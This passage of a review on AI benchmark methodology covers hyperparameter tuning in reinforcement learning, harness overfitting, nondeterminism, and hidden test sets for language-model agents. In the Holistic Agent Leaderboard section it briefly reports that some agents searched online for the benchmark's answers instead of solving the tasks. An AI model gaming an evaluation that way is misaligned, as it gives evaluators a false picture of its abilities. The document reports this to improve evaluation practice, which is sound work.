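Omi and colleagues then simulated smaller searches. On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, most of the improvement in score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team that stops tuning on such tasks when its scores level off may therefore have the wrong ranking. On Atari games the ranking settled sooner, within 10 to 25 settings, while the scores kept improving.

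The study also found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds for 92 percent of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Extra seeds cannot make up for a poor search. However, the 92 percent figure partly reflects the width of the search, since a wide range includes many poor settings. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings.

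Omi and colleagues averaged the best quarter of the 200 settings, because picking the single best would have brought back the bias toward settings that scored well by chance. As a check, they retrained with five seeds per combination and obtained similar rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.94 by interquartile mean and 0.83 by optimality gap.

The choice of datasets also affected the rankings, so careful tuning does not make a small or selective benchmark reliable. In random selections of ten continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first by both measures about 25 percent of the time. With 20 datasets, this fell to 15 percent.

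### Tuned best, default settings or equal tuning cost

Researchers disagree about which version of each algorithm a fair comparison should use.

One option is to tune every method as well as possible. If an algorithm still does badly after an extensive search, the problem is probably the algorithm, not its settings. Tuning every method also protects against claims that rest on weak baselines. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a new method appeared to beat DQN on Lunar Lander only because DQN had settings meant for another environment. Retuning DQN greatly improved its score. But they generally advise against reporting the best setting for each environment. The maximum is hard to estimate, and an algorithm with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky score. Few users could repeat such a search on a real system, such as one that cools a data centre.

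Default settings show how software performs when users install and run it unchanged, so they are a sensible basis for comparing two software packages. Using them also avoids the compute needed for tuning. Their weakness is that they were chosen for particular environments, which may resemble the test environments for one method but not for another. In JumpStart, the defaults of a popular library reached an interquartile mean of 0.47 on 25 held-out environments, compared with 0.93 after full tuning.

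Omi and colleagues took the best 10 percent of settings from other environments and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. This raised the score to 0.70 and achieved about half the gain of a full search, with no tuning on the held-out environments. Like the 2024 benchmark, this approach favours algorithms whose good settings work in many environments.

The third option is to give every method the same tuning effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, argues that algorithms should have a comparable opportunity to perform well but need not share hyperparameters. Eimer and colleagues take the same view. This removes the most obvious unfairness, where a new method gets hundreds of trials and the baseline gets none.

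Equal tuning effort is hard to define. Two teams can try the same number of settings but use very different amounts of computing time, because one algorithm trains more slowly. In their own experiment, the designers of the 2024 benchmark tried 72 settings for the two simpler algorithms and 48 for the two with neural networks. The simpler algorithms lost more performance when they had to use one setting everywhere, which the designers attribute to the larger search.

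Any single budget can also favour one method. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) re-analysed published results and found a case in which behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, was best if a user could test at most four trained policies in the real environment. Another algorithm was better with a larger budget. Both results are valid because they apply to users with different resources.

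Researchers can report performance at many tuning budgets instead of choosing one. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which compares two methods for training neural networks, uses 23 finished configurations for each method and workload. It puts them in random order, records the best result among the first one, two, three and so on, and averages over 10,000 orders. The resulting curve shows how quickly each method approaches its best score. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also simulates tuning many times, but measures the budget in test episodes. Such curves need no training beyond the original runs, although a different range of candidate settings could change them.

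Tuning budgets don't account for what developers already know about their own algorithm. They may have spent months learning which hyperparameter ranges are worth searching, but may not run the baseline until the final comparison. Patterson and colleagues recommend spending extra effort on the baselines, even at the risk of giving them a small advantage. They also suggest testing a baseline in environments where its developers reported good results, since those developers probably tuned it well there.

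## Task splits and repeatable runs for language-model agents (2023–2026)

Researchers trained Atari and PHYRE agents from scratch, so they knew which tasks the agents had learned from. From about 2023, many researchers instead took a finished language model, often from another company, and built an agent by writing a harness of prompts, tools and control code around it. Companies seldom disclose their models' training data in full, so outsiders usually cannot be sure that it excluded the test tasks.

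Developers now tuned the harness, which determined how the instructions were worded, which tools the model could use, how much of its earlier work it could see, and when it should stop. They ran the agent on some tasks, read the logs of its failures and edited the harness. Many benchmarks of this period were a single public list of tasks with no validation set, so developers had only the test tasks to tune on.

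Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that overfitting of this kind is much more serious than contamination of the model's training data. A model may not memorize a test task that appeared in its training data, but a developer can write the solution directly into the harness. In principle, a lookup table could score 100 percent on many agent benchmarks.

### Four levels of generality

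Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more its held-out tasks should differ from those available for tuning. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable holdout.

| Level | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | School maths problems | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
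| Task-specific | Booking flights | Problems under changed conditions, such as a new page layout | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any job on the web | Kinds of job that developers could not tune on | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Both web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues use "task" to mean a kind of job, such as booking a flight, which is closer to a task template than to a single PHYRE puzzle. PHYRE's within-template test resembles the first level, and its cross-template test is closer to the third.

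Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, and seven had neither a holdout nor a stated plan to add one. The count included holdouts that the designers had only promised. Many designers had not specified how general an agent their benchmark was for, so Kapoor and colleagues had to guess from their papers. The survey dates from July 2024 and does not cover later benchmarks.

### Hard-coded procedures on WebArena

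Kapoor and colleagues use WebArena to show what can happen without a holdout. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as GitLab, Reddit and an online shop. In one task, the agent must post a question in a forum about New York City.

At the time, an agent called STeP led WebArena's public ranking with 35.8 percent, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular tasks in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Such small risks add up because an agent may call dozens of procedures in one task. If each of 30 calls has a 1 percent chance of failing, at least one will fail in 26 percent of tasks.

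STeP's developers wanted to combine procedures for jobs known in advance, which is a legitimate aim. But a company choosing a web agent could easily mistake STeP's score for a measure of general skill on the web. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to score drastically lower on unseen websites, although they did not test this.

They also found that conditions varied between WebArena evaluations. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so an agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another fails more of them than an agent that spreads them out. STeP's developers had left out eight tasks and counted some incorrect results as successes.

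### Why runs differ at temperature zero

A language-model agent can behave differently each time it runs, even on a fixed list of tasks. A model writes text one token at a time, scoring every possible token at each position. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the top-scoring token. At temperature zero it always picks the top one, so the same prompt should produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting.

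The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order changes between runs because a server processes requests from several users in one batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. The calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but a user cannot control how many other requests arrive at the same time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how, when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can alter which one scores higher. Fixing the seed does not solve this, because a seed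 controls only random draws.

An agent rereads its own output at every later step, so one changed token can affect the rest of a run, while in a short answer it may be harmless. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs at temperature zero on the same bug in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then the agent planned to search for a particular class in the first run and to check the source code in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, inserted its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

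Software can remove the batch effect by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that such software has produced bit-identical outputs across repeated runs and changing batches, though with some drawbacks. Teams that run their own copy of a model can install it, but those using a commercial service depend on the provider to do so.

### Repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified

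Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much these differences affect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check the agent's repair. They ran each combination of three models and two harnesses ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Most published scores come from a single run. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points, and it was no lower than at the recommended temperature for any of the six combinations. Temperature zero can also hurt performance. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the problems at its recommended temperature but 20.4 percent at zero.

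The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much noise, two single runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about 35 percent of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16 percent of the time. A published gain of 2 or 3 points based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence. A team needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 2-point gain at the 5 percent significance level, and 36 runs of each to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point gain.

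Kapoor and colleagues calculated in 2024 that one pass over the full SWE-bench, which has more than 2,000 tasks, could cost over $8,000 at the limit of $4 per task that one agent's developers had set. At that rate, nine passes for each of two agents would have cost about $144,000. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that such costs may explain why papers on agents rarely include error bars. When they reran published agents five times each, many published scores were higher than the best of the five runs, and some published baseline scores were lower than the worst.

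Repeated runs that measure an agent's performance are different from retries that help it succeed. With its second harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five. All three figures correctly describe DeepSWE-preview's performance, so a comparison has to use the same measure for every agent compared.

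Retries can also make a complicated harness look better than it is. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, by calling GPT-4 up to five times and raising the temperature after each failure on the example tests. This did about as well as the best published agent they tested, and one of the complicated agents cost more than 50 times as much. A fair comparison therefore has to report cost or give both agents the same budget.

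### Containers, frozen websites and pinned versions

The environment can also make results vary. Files left over from one task can help or hinder an agent in the next, a software update can break a tool, and a live website can change between runs.

Containers deal with the first two. A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs, so that each attempt can start from the same state on any suitable machine. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend that designers specify exact tool versions, clear all old data before each task, and keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach. KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-processor code, shows why clearing matters. Its software left correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. (Identical conditions don't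 help if the grading is wrong, and their Agentic Benchmark Checklist revealed flawed grading in seven of ten popular benchmarks.)

Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a web environment when the benchmark is released and avoiding sites that keep changing. WebArena uses frozen copies of websites. Freezing makes results repeatable, but it also lets fixed solutions keep working, as determinism did in the Atari games. STeP's address trick is reliable partly because the Reddit copy never changes. Kapoor and colleagues would therefore like designers to add realistic changes to a website and keep them secret until the test. Each version could still be frozen, so that every agent faces the same changes.

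The model itself is the hardest part to keep fixed. While building a public ranking of agents for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. Some services that resell access to many models may also supply differently compressed versions under one name. Two teams can therefore request the same model and test different ones. Changes in the software that connects to a model can also break harnesses, as happened to several when OpenAI removed one option from two of its models. Teams can avoid unannounced replacements by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

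### Shared harnesses and adapted setups

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard was a response to the lack of comparable results. Its designers chose nine models and nine benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They then checked earlier evaluations of a slightly longer list of model versions and found that four or more of these had been tested with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

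The project's software, which its designers call a "harness", runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines, records every model call and calculates the cost. They call the agent's own prompts and tools a "scaffold". A developer only has to supply a function that takes a task and returns an answer. The project ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, and using parallel machines cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

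The stored logs revealed problems that scores alone would not have shown. Some agents searched for the benchmark online to find the answers instead of solving the task. The designers also discarded all results from one customer-service agent, whose prompt included worked examples, after automated log analysis revealed leaked data.

A shared harness makes it possible to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but the difference may not hold in another harness. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests with nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote themselves, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the problems and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent. With R2E-Gym, the harness in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained, the scores were 34.9 and 34.4 percent, a difference well within the noise.

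Adapting the setup to one model causes a similar problem. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a benchmark with the standard setup and 90 percent with a setup its developer adapted for it. The standard score allows a comparison with other models tested on the same setup, and the adapted score measures what this model can do with a suitable harness. Ranking the 90 percent against another model's standard score would credit the model with 20 points that came from the setup.

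### Searching for a harness on validation tasks

By 2026, several programs could tune a harness automatically. Typically, a language model reads the logs of failed attempts and edits the prompts or code, and the program tests each new version and keeps the best. Because such a program can try many versions quickly, separate test tasks are even more important than when a person tunes the harness.

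Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESSFLOW*, used a clear protocol on six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the shopping benchmark WebShop:

1. They divided each benchmark once, with a fixed seed, into 92 to 105 validation tasks and 186 to 210 test tasks.
2. Starting from the benchmark's own harness, a coding agent made 15 attempts to improve it. It could read the code, scores and logs of all earlier versions.
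3. They ran each working version five times on the validation tasks and selected the one with the best average.
4. They ran the selected version five times on the test tasks, which the search had never used, and reported the average.

The model was GPT-5.4-mini throughout. The average test score across the six benchmarks rose from 58.6 percent with the original harnesses to 69.5 percent. Meta-Harness, a rival search method given the same number of attempts, reached 65.5 percent. The improvement over the original harnesses is good evidence that gains from automated tuning can carry over to new tasks from the same benchmark.

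The best validation scores averaged 74.2 percent, nearly 5 points above the test result. Some of that gap probably comes from selecting the highest of up to 16 scores and from fitting the harness to the validation tasks. The test tasks may also have been harder, since the two sets contain different tasks. Comparing the original harness's scores on both sets would help separate the two explanations.

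The coding agent learned from the logs of the validation tasks, and the program then used the same tasks to choose between versions, so it could select a version with fixes for those particular tasks. This would not bias the test score, but it could lead the search to a worse harness. A separate training set would reduce the risk. Kapoor and colleagues used one in 2024 when they tuned prompts for a question-answering benchmark. They collected worked examples from 50 questions, compared prompts on another 50 and tested on 200 more.

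HarnessFlow's evaluation also used only one split per benchmark, whereas PHYRE has ten. The five test runs measure how much the selected harness's score varies on one set of tasks, but not how the result would change with another split or another search. This uncertainty matters most for small leads. HarnessFlow beat Meta-Harness by 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.3 points on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus.

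### New tasks after tuning on Terminal-Bench

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether tuned harnesses still work when new tasks arrive. It used difficult tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line. Three search methods each had 200 attempts to improve the same agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks and on a larger set that added ten new ones.

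One method, GEPA, rewrites the agent's prompt based on the agent's failures. It raised the score on the 12 tasks used for tuning from 62.5 to 70.8 percent, but on the enlarged set it scored 54.5 percent, lower than the untuned baseline's 56.8 percent. Wang and colleagues concluded that GEPA had overfitted.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each agent attempted each task twice, so the scores correspond to the following numbers of successes.

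| Agent | 12 tuned tasks (24 trials) | 10 new tasks (20 trials) | All 22 tasks (44 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 |

The middle column is the difference between the other two, assuming that the same trials count in both. GEPA trails the baseline by one trial in 44 on the enlarged set, and it led by only two trials in 24 on the tuned tasks. The new tasks alone are a fairer test of transfer, and on those GEPA trails by three trials in 20. If the two agents were equally good, a deficit at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time, even if all trials were independent.

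GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting than its score. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and most of the new text was lessons for individual tasks. Such lessons are unlikely to help with different tasks, though these counts are too small to show whether they did harm.

The overall winner was RELAI-VCL, which rejects any change that makes the agent fail tasks it could already solve. All three researchers work for RELAI.ai, the company that developed it. On the new tasks, RELAI-VCL did slightly worse than Meta Harness and succeeded in only three more trials than the baseline. In a second round, each method tuned its agent on all 22 tasks, which left no unseen tasks for testing. RELAI-VCL again came first, with 34 successes in 44 trials. The headline average of 76.4 percent combines this score on tuned tasks with the two earlier scores.

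### How well improvements carry over

A larger study under harsher conditions supports the concern about transfer. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that update their notes, skills or harness after each failure. It used ten models and four environments, then scored the agents on separate tasks with updates switched off. The agents often solved a failed task on a second try, but improved little on the unseen tasks and sometimes got worse.

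Some of the successful second tries were probably luck. The researchers chose tasks that a model had failed three times in a row, but a model with a 30 percent chance of success fails three times in a row 34 percent of the time. The results on unseen tasks don't have this problem. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, the final score on unseen tasks was no better than without lessons in four of five cases. These agents never learned from successes and received no scores. Agents that could learn from successful attempts improved more on unseen tasks, so the findings don't contradict HarnessFlow's gains.

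Evidence from WebArena suggests that reusing tasks can also do little harm. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) trained models on failed attempts after rewriting each goal to match what the agent had achieved. Ding collected the attempts on 612 of WebArena's tasks and held out the other 200. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B's scores on all 812 tasks with its scores on the held-out ones.

| Training method | 200 held-out tasks | All 812 tasks | Difference |
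|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHER, two judges | 26.5 | 27.8 | 1.3 |
| AgentHER, one judge | 25.7 | 27.0 | 1.3 |
| AWM | 22.4 | 23.4 | 1.0 |
| ETO | 21.0 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| Successful attempts only | 17.8 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| No further training | 8.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |

The scores differed by at most 1.3 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Ding attributes the drop on held-out tasks to overlap between training and test tasks, but this may overstate the effect of overlap. The model with no further training could not have benefited from the overlap, yet it lost about 5 percent of its score, much like the others. The held-out tasks may have been slightly harder.

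This evidence covers only one small model, and the full set includes the 200 held-out tasks, which makes the difference smaller. A score of 26.5 percent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, Ding trained the model's weights on recorded attempts, whereas STeP's developers wrote procedures for particular jobs by hand. The held-out tasks use the same websites, so the experiment cannot show how either kind of agent would do on new websites.

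In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) argue that held-out tasks from the same environment are a weak test because they share tools, grading methods and task designs with the training tasks. An agent can therefore gain from habits that work only in that environment. They trained a model on 363 office and web tasks, then tested it on 40 held-out tasks from the same collection and on five outside benchmarks. The model went from solving four of the 40 held-out tasks to solving 11, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. Its scores on the outside benchmarks rose by 2.8 to 9.6 points.

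The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the smaller gains don't measure exactly how much of the improvement was specific to the training environment. The results also come from a single training run. But two of the outside benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2, consist of software and command-line work, and the training collection contained no software-engineering tasks. The gains of 5.8 and 2.8 points on these benchmarks are closer to the kind of evidence that Kapoor and colleagues require for a general-purpose agent.

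## Test tasks kept hidden from developers (2024–2026)

When test tasks are public, a rule against tuning on them depends on developers' honesty, as it did with PHYRE. The tasks may also have been included in a language model's training data without its developer intending it. Some organisers therefore keep the test tasks private and run the agents for the developers.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

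In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that it had released in August 2024. Bjarnason and colleagues used this set to measure variation between runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

The first is faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems, or 59.4 percent. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a function with the exact name "get_annotation". Others checked for features that the description left out. That rate doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose the ones that models often failed. But if no agent could fairly solve those 82, the highest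 fair score would be 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

The second reason is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. The problems come from open-source projects whose code many companies use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The experiment shows that contamination occurred, but not how much it raised any model's score.

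The two faults also interact, since a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that requires a name the task description doesn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included the memorized fact that Django 4.1 had introduced a parameter the tests required. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

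Hiding the tasks would have addressed only contamination, and it would have kept outsiders from finding the faulty tests. OpenAI now recommends the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but future models can train on those tasks too.

### How ARC Prize runs its hidden tests

The nonprofit ARC Prize maintains three benchmarks with hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test taker infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions, so an agent has to explore each game to discover its goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the games into three sets.

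| Set | Games | Who receives them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Demonstration |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests | Scores for commercial models |
| Private | 55 | ARC Prize and a few partners | Contest results |

The two hidden sets correspond to two ways of running a test. In the contests, developers submit code that runs on Kaggle without internet access, so it can read the tasks but cannot send them anywhere. Models that run only on a company's own servers cannot be tested this way, so ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to the company's interface, under an agreement that the company will not retain them.

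The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. It ran as follows:

1. Teams developed their programs on the public tasks.
2. They submitted code during the contest and saw its score on the semi-private tasks.
3. After the deadline, they had to publish their code before learning their final score.
4. ARC Prize reported the scores on the private tasks once, and these decided the prizes.

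*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The winning program solved 24 percent of the private tasks.

Separating the live scores from the final ones corrected an earlier mistake. From 2020 to 2024, four contests had used the same 100 hidden tasks for live feedback, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that participants received about 10,000 scores on them. Even for 10,000 programs fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with 100 tasks guarantees only that every score is within about 25 points of the true rate. These programs were not fixed in advance, because teams could revise them after each score. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) calls the risk of overfitting substantial, but nobody measured how much occurred. (The Ladder tackles the same problem by releasing less information per attempt.)

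Companies also get limited feedback. ARC Prize tells them not to use its evaluations as a development tool, and it caps the cost of each semi-private run at $10,000.

The official ARC-AGI-3 ranking excludes scores on the public games. To show why, the benchmark's designers released a harness that scores 100 percent on all 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from people, much as the Brute replayed Atari games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on the same games and cautions that these scores apply only to the public set. One prize-winning team in the 2026 contest told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict its leaderboard score.

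### Hidden tasks that resemble public ones

Keeping test tasks secret helps less if the public tasks are very similar. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on the grid puzzles, it sent each grid as numbers, without mentioning colours or the benchmark's name. But the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)", and green is the colour ARC uses for 3. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They believe this familiarity helps models on the hidden puzzles, but they could not measure how much it helps or tell whether any company intended it.

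In response, ARC-AGI-3 uses hidden games whose mechanics mostly don't appear in the public ones. Its designers also tested whether specialised harnesses transfer, by taking harnesses that researchers had built for three public games and trying them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a version of the game TR87, compared with 0 without it, but on another game, BP35, it scored 0 either way. The ARC-AGI-3 paper concludes that gains on familiar games do not carry over. But neither game was among the three used to build the harnesses, so these examples show uneven transfer, not a complete lack of it.

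Developers can still train a model on games of the same general kind. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a record at the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by another designer, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models. The tie fits The Decoder's explanation but doesn't confirm it, since the two benchmarks may test different skills.

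### Replacing the tasks regularly

Organisers can also limit contamination by writing new tasks, because a model cannot have trained on a task written after its training ended. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year, partly because companies' servers repeatedly receive the semi-private tasks.

When the hidden tasks change, scores from different dates no longer measure the same thing. Suppose agent A solves 60 percent of January's tasks and agent B solves 66 percent of June's. B may be better, or June's tasks may be easier. The organiser can find out by running A on June's tasks, but only if A is still available in its original form. Companies retire models, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some replace a model's weights under the same name. Reusing some of January's tasks in June would provide a basis for comparing the scores, but those tasks are the most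 likely to have leaked.

New versions of a benchmark can also differ greatly in difficulty. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that one configuration of the model scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 88.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

Contests can avoid the problem by rerunning entries on new tasks. In one contest on AIcrowd, the tasks are randomly generated neural networks. The organisers explain in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that after each phase they rerun participants' selected entries on new networks generated from private seeds, and that only these results count towards the prizes. All entries face the same new tasks, and the organisers can generate enough of them to separate close competitors. The Procgen competition of 2020 went further by withholding whole games. Both contests used a program to generate as many tasks as they needed,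 which is much harder to do for software repairs or office work.

### The AssetOpsBench contest

A contest at the data science conference CODS 2025 shows how much can be learned from a very small hidden test. It used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults in a chiller a particular sensor can detect. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*.

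The contest had two tracks. Teams in the planning track changed only the prompts that produce a plan, and teams in the execution track changed only the code that carries out the plan. Every agent ran in the same container with the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B.

Of 149 registered teams, 24 scored above zero and 11 completed both tracks. During the contest, each track scored entries on 11 public scenarios. Teams saw their results but not the questions, although the organisers had drawn these from a published collection of 141. Each team could make up to 50 attempts, but this limit was hard to enforce because 78 of the teams had listed more than one user account. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden scenarios.

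| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Correlation of public and hidden ranks | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the mean fell by 11.3 points, slightly more than one scenario out of 11. The organisers had selected each team's best public result, so some fall was likely. An agent that solves half of such scenarios has a standard error of about 15 points on a set of 11, so a few lucky attempts could inflate its best score by that much. The hidden scenarios may also have been harder to plan for. Rerunning the selected entries on the public scenarios would help separate luck from difficulty.

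The mean execution score hardly changed between the public and hidden tasks, but the order of the teams did. The public leader fell from 8 solved scenarios to 5, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. The rank correlation was −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict performance on the hidden tasks.

Thirteen teams are too few to support that conclusion. Under a standard approximation, the artanh of the correlation has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.32 here. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.75 to 0.49, which corresponds to correlations from −0.64 to 0.45. The true correlation could therefore be zero, moderately positive or strongly negative. If it were 0.5, a contest of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

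The interval is evidence against close agreement between the two rankings. But with only 11 scenarios on each side, close agreement was unlikely even if every agent was as good on the hidden scenarios as on the public ones. Suppose the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 15 points to each score. The expected correlation is then 10² / (10² + 15²), or about 0.3. Coarse scores made close agreement even harder, because the thirteen teams had only five different public scores. Many teams were therefore tied, and a single scenario could move a team past several others.

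Unfamiliar equipment probably doesn't explain the change in order. Patel and colleagues describe the hidden scenarios as coming from unseen classes of equipment, but the questions in their appendix are mostly about the same chillers. For example, one public question asks which Chiller 6 failures can be detected from its supply temperature, and a hidden one asks which failures temperature sensors can detect. This makes the hidden test closer to PHYRE's within-template test than to its cross-template test.

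The evidence for planning is better. Teams with a good public rank tended to have a good hidden rank too, though the paper gives two values for the correlation: 0.69 for 20 teams in the main results, and 0.62 with a p-value of 0.04 in an appendix. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a correlation of 0.62 would have that p-value with about 11 teams, so the appendix may cover only the teams that completed both tracks.

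The hidden test had limited influence on the prizes. In each track, public scores counted for 60 percent and hidden scores for 30 percent. The winning team scored 45.45 on the hidden scenarios in both tracks, which was below the average for the execution track. The remaining 10 percent came from a measure of semantic similarity, which the organisers had left on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place.

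### Ranking agents by predictive validity

Partly in response to this contest, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking agents by predictive validity instead of average score. They define it as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used for the ranking and their ranks on other tasks. They suggest three tests of increasing difficulty:

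- **Held-out scenarios:** rank the agents on a random part of the benchmark and check the ranking on the rest.
- **Other equipment:** rank them on all types of equipment except one, such as hydraulic pumps, and check the ranking on that type.
- **Altered questions:** reword the questions, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details.

A correlation describes a whole ranking, so the proposal also scores each agent. The score is the agent's average minus penalties for ranks that vary between the tests and for uneven results across scenarios. The weights are not yet fixed.

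Patel and colleagues also set conditions for withdrawing their position. Under the first, they would withdraw it unless the correlation is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests, since rankings that transfer well would leave no problem to solve. They count the contest's correlation of −0.13 as partial support.

The contest gives the proposal little support. It offers one kind of hidden test, but the condition requires two. In execution, the whole interval for the correlation lies below the 0.85 threshold. In planning, the same approximation gives an interval from 0.36 to 0.87, so the correlation could still exceed the threshold.

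The threshold also ignores noise, which is a more basic problem. With 11 scenarios in each set and the spread of skill assumed above, the correlation would nearly always be below 0.85 even if skill transferred perfectly. Each set would need about 140 scenarios for the expected correlation to reach 0.85. A fairer test would compare the correlation between different kinds of task with the correlation between two random halves of the same kind of task. The second correlation shows how much disagreement luck alone produces.

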